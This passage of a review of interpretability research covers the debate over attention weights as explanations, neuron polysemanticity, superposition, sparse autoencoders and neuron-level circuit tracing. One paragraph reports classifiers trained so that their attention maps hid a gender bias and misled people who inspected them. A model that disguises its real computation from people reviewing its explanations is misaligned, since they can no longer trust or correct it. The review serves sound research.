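The two-word example suggests why this happens. An LSTM spreads information from each word to its neighbours, so the vectors at different positions can carry much the same evidence. When they do, the weights the network gives them matter little. This is why Jain and Wallace suspected the encoder was the cause. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) provides some support. When an LSTM was trained to keep its vectors distinct, the correlation between attention and gradients rose by an average of 65% in relative terms. It rose from 0.16 to 0.70 on one question-answering task, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI.

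Mohankumar and colleagues also criticised Kendall's τ because the order of the many unimportant words adds noise. Jain and Wallace had conceded this, but pointed out that the same noise should weaken the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was generally much stronger than attention's agreement with either. They did not treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth, which was wise because gradients can be misleading under saturation.

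### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiments with replaced weights. They argued that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so weights that an experimenter inserts separately for each text do not belong to any model that training could produce. They were also not surprised that an experimenter can rearrange 179 weights, the number in an average film review, without changing the model's single output score. Finally, they argued that attention could provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

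Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all, by training models with attention weights fixed to be equal for all words. On two news datasets, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, barely changed. It fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped both datasets, arguing that attention cannot explain a decision that does not need it. They also trained eight models from different random starting points and found that some variation in the attention weights is normal.

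They then trained an adversary over a whole dataset. It learned to imitate the original model's predictions while keeping its attention far from the original's, with the loss

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the adversary and b the original model, TVD measures the difference between their predictions, KL the difference between their weights, and λ how strongly training rewards the second difference. Such adversaries existed. On film reviews, one scored 0.905, about the same as the original, with weights at a distance of 0.615 out of a possible 0.693. On diabetes, a similar distance cost accuracy, and the score fell from 0.775 to 0.690.

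Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the adversary's weights were as informative as the original ones by giving both to a simple model that processes each word without its context and combines the words using the weights it receives. The table shows the F1 scores of the original LSTM and this word-by-word model.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Word model, equal weights | Word model, LSTM's weights | Word model, adversary's weights |
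|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the word model on every dataset, and the adversary's weights hurt it on both sets of film reviews. Learned attention therefore contains information about which words matter for the task. But these results don't establish what the LSTM itself used, because the word model is a different model, and someone who knew which words express praise could also supply useful weights.

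Training an adversary also tests something different from shuffling. The adversary is a new network that may reach the same predictions in a different way, so its existence doesn't show that the first network's weights misdescribe the first network. Shuffling tests the first network directly. Its weakness, as Wiegreffe and Pinter noted, is that the network never operates with shuffled weights in practice. But if a prediction stays the same through 100 shuffles, that is still good evidence that it didn't depend on how the weight was distributed.

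Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on what one wants from an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to people, while a faithful one matches what the model computed. They held that earlier work offering plausible explanations still stood, but that the adversaries should make anyone who expected a single faithful explanation more cautious.

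### Removing what the model attends to

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, an independent study from the same year, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim about attention. They asked only whether the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance to the decision, regardless of what information those vectors carry about the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. The classifiers sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes.

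Serrano and Smith found that removing the most heavily weighted item usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but in most cases the decision stayed the same. They then removed items in ranked order, highest first, until the decision flipped. In every model with an encoder that mixes neighbouring words, the texts where ranking by gradient flipped the decision sooner outnumbered those where ranking by attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without such an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits the explanation that the encoder spreads evidence across words.

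This comparison is fairer than a correlation with gradients because it uses the removals to test both rankings, without assuming that either is correct. Serrano and Smith called attention a noisy predictor of importance. They tested only text classifiers with a single kind of attention, and warned that the multi-headed attention in transformers might behave differently.

### How far the dispute was settled

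In *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), Bibal, Cardon and colleagues surveyed the papers that had built on the 2019 exchange and found that many did not cite one another. Part of the disagreement came from the choice of task. Shikhar Vashishth and colleagues had found that attention works like a simple gate and its weights explain little when a model classifies a single text, but that altering the weights seriously harms performance when the model relates two texts, as in translation or SNLI. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) offers similar evidence, since it tried to train adversaries like Wiegreffe and Pinter's for question answering and inference but did not obtain clearly different weights.

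The one experiment that both sides had accepted was also criticized. Michael Neely and colleagues compared attention with several established explanation methods and found little agreement between any of them. They concluded that agreement between methods is a poor test, because using it means assuming that one of them is already right. Bibal and colleagues left open how to measure faithfulness.

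Danish Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers on data with a gender bias and added a penalty for attention on words such as "he" and "she". The classifiers kept using those words, but the words disappeared from the attention maps, and people who saw the maps believed the classifiers were unbiased.

*Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts to make attention weights better explanations, including sparser weights, corrections for the size of the value vectors, and a method that removes the part of the weights that cancels out in the weighted sum. The last two address the problems in the two-word example. Sparser weights look easier to read, but Bibal and colleagues cite evidence that they can make the explanations less faithful. Bibal and colleagues were more hopeful about training attention to match the words that people mark as important. Such training makes the maps more plausible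 by design, so it is not by itself evidence that they are faithful.

### What was left unstated

Researchers disputed this assumption more publicly than most, in the titles of their papers. Wiegreffe and Pinter first published their argument against Jain and Wallace's paper as a blog post. Jain and Wallace revised the paper in response, and each pair thanked the other in print.

Researchers on both sides also put their retreats on record, though not always prominently. Jain and Wallace acknowledge in a footnote that one of them had earlier presented attention as a source of interpretability. Wiegreffe had co-written a 2018 paper on predicting medical codes from clinical notes, which Jain and Wallace list among those claiming that attention makes models interpretable. In their reply, she and Pinter narrow the claim for such work to plausibility and give reasons. Both are stated but partial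 retreats by the definitions used here.

Jain and Wallace describe the assumption that attention weights explain a model's output as often implicit, and Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, likewise write that researchers rarely spelled it out. As a result, it was unclear what each earlier paper had claimed. The 2018 paper on medical codes had asked people to judge its explanations, so plausibility is a reasonable standard for it. But Choi and colleagues had written that their model detects *influential* visits, which is a claim about what drives the prediction, so plausibility is not enough to support it.

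Later accounts can also oversimplify the outcome. Kadem and Zheng credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with resolving the dispute by arguing that causal intervention is necessary. But Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on the definition of explanation, and their experiments retrained models with different attention weights rather than removing parts of them.

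### From weights to heads

The transformer gave researchers a new object to study, the attention head. BERT, an influential language model from 2018, has 144 heads, and Kevin Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that some of them specialise in grammar. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), individual heads linked verbs to their objects, or nouns to their determiners, with more than 75% accuracy. Such results describe what a component does across many texts, whereas the heat maps of 2014 to 2018 were meant to explain single outputs.

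A readable attention pattern does not show that the model needs the attention head that produces it. Paul Michel and colleagues tested this in 2019 by setting the output of one head at a time to zero, and found that most of BERT's heads contributed little. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reviews such experiments and finds mixed results. The important heads are mostly not the readable ones when experimenters disable one head and leave the rest alone, but if they penalise the number of heads and let the others adapt, the heads that remain tend to be readable.

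Ablation has its own difficulties, which Kadem and Zheng describe. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant. Setting a head's output to zero may also give the rest of the network an input it never normally receives, so some experimenters substitute the head's average output.

Induction heads show how an explanation can combine attention patterns with intervention. They help a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose that a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again. At the position of "Lovelace", a head in an early layer has copied the information that the preceding word was "Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer computes a query that matches this information, gives most of its weight to "Lovelace", and passes on a value that makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next word. This account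 covers the queries, keys and values, and experimenters can test it. If it is correct, removing either head should weaken the model's ability to complete such sequences.

Researchers have kept part of the old assumption, since they still use the weights to see where a head takes information from, but they use the values and interventions to find out what that information is and whether it matters. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why language models sometimes use a word after an instruction to avoid it, calls attention a "routing" signal for this reason. Where the pull towards the forbidden word was strongest, the word's mention in the instruction received average attention of 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The weights did not distinguish failure from success, although something in the model's computation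 must have differed between the two.

The shift to studying attention heads does not look like an unstated abandonment of the view that attention weights explain a model's output. Clark's and Michel's papers appeared in the same year as the dispute over that view, so the dispute can hardly have prompted all the work on heads. Someone who still trusted attention heat maps could also have wanted to know what each head does in general.

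### Attention maps in 2025 and 2026

Applied researchers still offer attention as an explanation, at least in some fields. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses a model's attention over sentences to explain its predictions of which laws apply to a court case. The paper cites both sides of the 2019 dispute, treats attention as one explanation among several, and checks how predictions change when the most heavily weighted sentences are removed. This check is a considerable improvement on showing a heat map alone. Serrano and Smith's results suggest that it is most informative when compared with removing the same number of sentences chosen by another ranking. This is only one paper, so it doesn't show how common such care is.

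General overviews often state the pre-2019 assumption that attention weights show what matters to a model alongside the objection to it. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) calls the weights a "direct indication" of what is most important to a model, then reports the dispute over that claim. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) says that the weights allow readers to inspect which positions influence each output, but warns that they do not always correspond to importance.

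Specialists are also trying to explain attention itself. Circuit tracing that holds attention weights fixed can describe what passes through a head but not why the head gave weight to one position rather than another. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) uses singular value decomposition to break each head's query, key and value matrices into directions. Each direction responds to particular features in the head's input vectors. An automated procedure then writes a description of each direction and tests how well the description predicts which texts activate it.

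The method produced readable descriptions for some directions when applied to the three strongest in every head of Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model. Many others scored zero, possibly because they respond to something more abstract than particular words. The method also found heads with several functions. One head in layer 11, which earlier methods would have labelled the "Halloween head", also has directions that track positions in the text.

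## Single neurons as the units of meaning

Researchers found neurons with several functions years before they found attention heads like that. Neurons are a natural place to look for meaning, because a layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. If every neuron were monosemantic, responding to one recognisable property of the input, researchers could label the neurons one at a time and read the weights between them as rules for combining those properties.

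Some researchers doubted from the start that single neurons were the units of meaning. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared units in the upper layers of networks with random mixtures of those units and found no difference under several kinds of analysis. They suggested that meaning lies in "the space, rather than the individual units".

### What researchers claimed for neurons

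Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, put that suggestion to a test. They used a large set of pictures with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit of an image classifier, they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceeded, and marked the region U of each picture where the unit passed it. They then compared U with the region L that carried the label for a concept such as "lamp", adding up the areas over the whole dataset:

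score = area(U ∩ L) / area(U ∪ L)

A unit counted as a detector for the concept if its score exceeded 0.04. Two regions of 100 pixels each reach that score when they share only 8 pixels. This low threshold is partly justified because U covers only the unit's strongest responses and cannot fill a large object.

Bau and colleagues then rotated the activations of 256 units in one layer at random, which turned each unit into a mixture of all 256. The rotation destroys no information, because the next layer can undo it. If Szegedy and colleagues were right, the mixtures should have matched about as many concepts as the original units. They matched 80% fewer, which is good evidence that a network's own neurons are special directions.

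Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit could pass the threshold for several concepts, but kept only the top-ranked label for their analysis, so the single label is not evidence that each neuron has a single meaning. They also expected some concepts to be spread over several units. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had already described neurons that seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated pictures. An image generated to activate one of them combined a yellow dog with a bathtub.

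*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made the most ambitious case for studying neurons. It called features "the fundamental unit of neural networks" and defined a feature as a direction, which could be a single neuron or a combination of several. In practice the researchers mostly studied neurons, and they wrote that thousands of hours of this work had convinced them that neurons are typically understandable. Their best example was a family of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detect curves at different angles. They gave seven kinds of evidence that these neurons are curve detectors. For one of these, they set the detectors' weights by hand and found that the result behaved much like the original.

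The same essay describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. They hoped to "unfold" such neurons into pure ones or to train networks that lack them. So they held that most neurons have one meaning and that researchers could fix the exceptions.

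By 2023, language models could label neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 text that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and asked for a short description. GPT-4 then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activations. Of 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI's announcement acknowledged that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly" and listed polysemantic neurons among the possible reasons. GPT-4's limits as an explainer may also have contributed, since people wrote better descriptions.

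*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested those descriptions more strictly. One test checked whether a neuron activated on all and only the texts that refer to the described concept, and another intervened on the neuron to see whether it carried the concept to the output. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates and little causal effect.

Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh worked on *Zoom In*, which described polysemantic neurons in 2020, and they were still labelling neurons three years later in the GPT-4 project. Both teams assumed that neurons were a good enough place to start, without assuming that every neuron has only one meaning.

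### What happens when neurons are removed

A neuron with a clear meaning might still do little for the network. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the neurons that look most meaningful are also the ones that matter. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of picture:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

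μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's errors increased.

In a network that reads handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage removing it did (rank correlation 0.095). In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. In a larger ImageNet network, selective units again mattered no more than others. Morcos and colleagues warned that methods built on highly selective units "may be misleading".

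They also pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, which limits what the result shows about meaning. A curve detector responds to curves in pictures of every class, so it scores close to zero on this measure even if it has only one meaning.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied within months. It looked at accuracy class by class and found that removing some units greatly reduces accuracy on a few classes, even when overall accuracy barely changes. Units were more specialised in this way than random directions, but only slightly more important for overall accuracy.

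Morcos then questioned the method both sides had used. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argued that removing single units can be misleading because of redundancy, as it is with attention heads, and that it cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They instead penalised selectivity during training. In a follow-up summarised in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), they found that networks with less selective units coped better with naturalistic corruption of their input images.

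Despite this, researchers who used network dissection kept studying individual neurons. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports units that responded to trees in networks trained without a "tree" label. It also shows that changing a few units can add or remove trees and doors in generated pictures.

### Three features in two dimensions

Olah and colleagues offered an explanation for polysemantic neurons in 2020. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and in the next layer the network spreads the car information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons, as long as features that share neurons, such as cars and dogs, rarely appear together.

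The smallest interesting case has three features and only two dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, place the three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0)
w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)
w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network stores three non-negative feature values, f₁, f₂ and f₃, as the vector h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃. To read feature i back, it takes the dot product wᵢ · h. Each direction wᵢ has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others, so every active feature lowers the other two readings by half its value. A ReLU then replaces negative readings with zero.

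| Stored values (f₁, f₂, f₃) | Readings before the ReLU | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes all the interference and recovery is exact. When two are active, the readings are too low and the weaker feature can vanish. When all three are equally active, h is zero, and no decoder can distinguish this from an empty input.

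The scheme is therefore useful only if features are sparse, meaning rarely active. If each of the three is active independently on 1% of inputs, two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000, compared with half of all inputs if each is active half the time. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles, but larger spaces have room for many more features because the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n.

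The example also shows why superposition makes neurons hard to read. The first coordinate of h is f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃, so a researcher who treated it as a neuron would find that it responds to all three features. But a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a network stores more features than it has neurons. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored at right angles along two neurons. If a network rotates this arrangement by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, even though the features don't interfere and nothing is in superposition.

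### From repairing neurons to replacing them

The AI company Anthropic, where Olah worked by then, first tried to repair the neurons. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained language models with a different nonlinear function, which multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share of the layer's total:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

For two neurons with inputs 4 and 1, the function gives about 3.8 and 0.05. A strongly active neuron therefore suppresses the others, which discourages the network from spreading one feature over many neurons. People who rated neurons without knowing which model they came from found a recognisable meaning in more of the new model's neurons, and the model predicted text about as well as before. But Elhage and colleagues also found signs that the design had made some features easier to read by hiding others.

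Three months later, many of the same researchers studied superposition directly in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU. When the features were nearly always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The results confirmed that superposition happens, but Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

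"Toy Models of Superposition" was blunter about neurons than the 2020 work, stating that in large language models "it actually seems rare for neurons to correspond to clean features". Yet its working definition of a feature was still a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The definition now relied on neurons in a hypothetical larger network instead of those in a real one.

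Elsewhere, researchers already commonly preferred directions to single neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives polysemantic neurons as one of the main reasons for this preference.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic stopped trying to make each neuron have a single meaning. They instead trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and obtained more than 4,000 learned features that people found easier to interpret than the neurons. They wrote that the neuron had turned out not to be a natural unit for human understanding. They also explained that they had abandoned the strategy behind the softmax linear unit because counterexamples had persuaded them that a network can lower its prediction error by giving a neuron several meanings, even when few neurons are active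 at once.

This is a stated retreat, and they put it at the front of a prominent paper.

### Neurons against learned features

Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained the SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. The researchers wanted to know whether an SAE's latents, the entries in its dictionary, merely duplicated the neurons of earlier layers, which would have made the SAE pointless.

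"Scaling Monosemanticity" compared a random subset of latents, from an SAE with about a million, with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The paper also examined 50 random neurons and 50 random latents, and described the neurons as "significantly less interpretable" because a typical neuron activated in several unrelated contexts.

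They then automated the comparison with 100 neurons and 100 latents. Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each one and used the description to predict its activations on text the model had not seen. The latents scored significantly higher on average, and they also did better on a separate rubric that rated from 0 to 3 how well the activating text fitted the description.

These comparisons were fair in using real neurons and random samples, but they favoured units that are usually inactive. Fewer than 300 of the million latents were active on an average word fragment, whereas neurons in most language models have a nonzero value on every input, often a small one. A short description of a neuron therefore has to account for far more activity. The comparisons left open whether a neuron's *strongest* activations have a single meaning, and they didn't test whether neurons are adequate for tracing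 circuits.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that neurons did as well as SAE latents. Their research organisation, Transluce, first made this result public in November 2025. The result depended on two changes to how earlier work had treated neurons.

They changed where they measured. The neurons of a transformer sit in its MLP blocks, which alternate with the attention layers. In each block the model computes a long list h of neuron activations and then multiplies it by a matrix, called the down-projection, to get a shorter output m for the residual stream:

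m = W_down h

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 2 and its column in W_down begins 0.5, −0.3, 0.4. The neuron then adds 1.0, −0.6 and 0.8 to the first three coordinates of m, and it also changes thousands of others. Describing what this single neuron did in coordinates of m therefore takes a great many coordinates. Earlier circuit studies had used those coordinates as their "neuron" baseline. The coordinates are not neurons in the usual interpretability sense, because no nonlinear function acts on them one at a time, so nothing encourages features to align with them.

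Arora and colleagues measured h instead. Their task was subject-verb agreement, in which the language model Llama 3.1 8B has to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked the parts of the model by importance, kept the top few, replaced everything else with its average value and computed

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

where each term is the model's preference for the correct verb and "empty" means that every part has its average value. If the full model's preference is 4, the circuit's is 3.6 and the empty model's is 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. A second score, completeness, measures how much of the preference survives when only the circuit is removed, and should be close to 0. Measuring h gave circuits about 100 times smaller than measuring m, and closed most of the gap with SAEs.

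Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by changing how they ranked the parts. Earlier studies used integrated gradients, which here took ten backward passes through the model and gave noisy estimates. The new method, RelP, takes one. It treats the model as linear around the text being studied, holding fixed the attention weights and the factors that rescale the model's activations. The nonlinear function in Llama's neurons is x × σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1, and RelP also holds σ(x) at its current value. Where the model multiplies two signals, RelP gives each half the credit. The contributions in each layer then add up to the same total, a property that the inventors of integrated gradients had wanted for pixels. RelP affects only the ranking, and the final tests ran on the unaltered model.

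With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting a neuron separately at each position in the text. The model has roughly 459,000 neurons. SAE circuits needed about as many parts, but the neurons required no extra training and left no reconstruction error, whereas SAEs only approximate the activations.

The same method reproduced a well-known result that Anthropic had obtained with transcoders. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to identify the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. Arora and colleagues traced 257 important neurons, picked out 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model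 named the capital of another state. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

This is strong evidence that neurons are useful for tracing circuits, but weaker evidence that each neuron has a single meaning. Faithfulness measures whether a few parts are enough to produce a behaviour on certain texts, and a neuron can be one of those parts and still do something unrelated on other texts. The published labels suggest that some neurons do this. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un".

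### Learned features that match neurons

If neurons do this well, some of the success of learned features may come from neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) checked whether transcoder latents match individual neurons. Like a neuron, each latent has one direction that determines what activates it and another that determines what it adds to the output. They counted a latent as a match if both its directions had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). They also split each neuron in two, because neurons in current models can have positive or negative activations and respond to different inputs in each case.

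Across 13 public transcoders for the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, matching latents were rare in the early layers but accounted for around half of all activity in the late layers. They made up a much smaller share of the dictionaries, but each was active more than ten times as often as the average non-matching latent. In Gemma 3, their share of late-layer activity rose from 57.9% in the smallest model to 82.8% in the largest, and their share of the dictionary rose from 5.9% to 37.1%.

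This is compatible with the finding that 82% of Claude's latents had no similar neuron, although the two appear to conflict. Templeton and colleagues weighted every latent equally, and most transcoder latents also match no neuron when counted that way. They also studied the residual stream, which mixes the output of many layers, whereas a transcoder approximates a single MLP block.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders, differing only in their random starting weights, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the latents that appeared in both. These matching latents were also more reliable than the rest.

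| Dictionary size | Latents that recur | Recurring latents that match a neuron | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 48% |

Of the dictionary's million latents, about 22,000 recurred, which is close to the layer's 20,480 units if you count each neuron twice. The matching latents also agreed with the original block's gradients better than the rest did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the matching latents alone scored about 0.3, the same as the whole transcoder, and the remaining latents scored about 0.05.

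Training choices affect these figures. In one of the two training set-ups, many of the other latents had barely moved from their random starting directions, so they may have failed to recur because training was poor, not because the layer contains nothing else. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the latents at neuron directions, 92% remained similar to a neuron after training, compared with 11% from a random start.

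Transcoders still have three clear advantages over neurons. They reconstruct the block's output more accurately, even after the neurons get a trained correction. They are also far better at detecting particular pairs of words. In a test with 1,500 pairs, the best latent's strongest activation fell on the right pair 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for neurons. Finally, transcoder latents were noticeably easier to interpret when the test included weaker activations, although the two were about equal on their strongest activations.

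When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", no single neuron in the layer under study represents the colour, but a dictionary can recover it. Three polysemantic neurons are active together, and the transcoder combines two to four neurons into a latent that means "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski consider this preliminary evidence of real polysemanticity that transcoders can resolve. They used only automated tests of interpretability and studied mainly dense models. In an initial test on a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons but uses only a few at a time, the neurons detected 20.1% of the word pairs.

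### Networks built to have readable neurons

OpenAI returned to neurons another way, by changing how the network is trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They then took simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and removed every part of the model that the task did not need. The remaining circuits were small and often contained neurons that represented natural concepts, with connections a person could follow.

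This revives the strategy that Bricken and colleagues had given up, but with a different kind of sparsity. The softmax linear unit limited how many neurons were active at once, while Gao and colleagues limited how many connections each neuron has. At a given size, models with fewer connections are less capable, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by current standards. Their attempts to link such models to ordinary ones were preliminary. Gao had worked on the 2023 project to label GPT-2's neurons, and on SAEs in between, so researchers who move to learned features can later return to neurons.

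### How much a weak baseline mattered

A weak baseline cannot explain why researchers moved away from neurons. Olah and colleagues had documented polysemantic neurons by 2020, years before anyone compared neuron circuits with SAE circuits. The 2023 and 2024 comparisons that favoured learned features also used real neurons. The newer results on neurons do not restore the assumption that each neuron has one meaning, because the weaker activations of neurons and the case of "red" both count against it.

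The weak baseline did help spread a stronger conclusion, that neurons are not worth using at all. Arora and colleagues describe a general belief that neurons are unsuitable units for circuits, and trace it to studies that measured the wrong coordinates. They also point out that Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing paper compared transcoders with neurons chosen by the size of their activations, and did not run its own gradient-based tracing on neurons. The selection method matters because a very active neuron may have no effect on the answer.

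Shabalin and Piotrowski examined another comparison from the same paper, in which neurons did worse than transcoders both at reconstructing a block's output and at preserving the model's predictions. They got the same result when they kept only the most active neurons. But when they trained a single linear map to correct the output, the neurons preserved the predictions better than transcoders did, though they still reconstructed the output less well. Whether the corrected version is the fairer baseline is debatable, because the map adds training that raw neurons don't need. But transcoders need far more training, so allowing a small correction seems reasonable.

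Researchers had stated and justified the view that neurons often have several meanings, but they did much less to justify leaving neurons out of later comparisons. A reader could easily have taken evidence that neurons have several meanings as evidence that they could be left out. Arora and colleagues recommend that every new dictionary method include a comparison with neurons, measured before the down-projection. Shabalin and Piotrowski add that researchers should keep only the 64 or so most active neurons in a layer and treat positive and negative activations as separate units.

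## Sparse autoencoders and the assumptions of dictionary learning

Researchers who stopped relying on single neurons turned to dictionary learning. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used this technique to describe small patches of nature photographs, requiring each patch to be a weighted sum of a few patterns from a learned set. Most of the learned patterns were short edges at different angles, like those that some cells in the visual cortex respond to. Barez and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as building directly on this work.

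Classical methods search for the weights separately for each data point. K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006, alternates between two steps. It holds the dictionary fixed and looks for a good combination of at most k entries for each data point, then adjusts the entries one at a time to reduce the remaining error. Finding the best combination is intractable for large problems, and even approximate searches are slow on billions of data points.

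An SAE replaces the search with an encoder, a single layer that computes all the weights in one step, and a decoder that rebuilds the activations from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the model's activation vector and f lists the activations of the SAE's latents, none of which can be negative. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry, a direction in activation space. The two b terms are constants that training adjusts along with the matrices. Training reduces the loss

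L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by λ, and it pushes most latents to zero on any one input. Experimenters fix the length of every column at 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking f and lengthening the columns.

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods before settling in 2023 on the sparse autoencoder, a simpler method that could handle their 8 billion data points. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself could not read from its activations, since the model has only ordinary layers to read them with.

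### Five assumptions

Anyone who reads an SAE's latents as the model's own features makes five assumptions:

1. Features are linear. The model represents a property by adding a multiple of a fixed direction to its activations, and properties that occur together simply add up.
2. Features are one-dimensional. One direction and one number, the strength, are enough to describe each property.
3. Features are sparse, so only a few are present in any one input.
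4. Features are confined to a layer, so the activations at one place in the model contain all of a feature.
5. Features are uniquely recoverable. One dictionary is correct, and training finds it.

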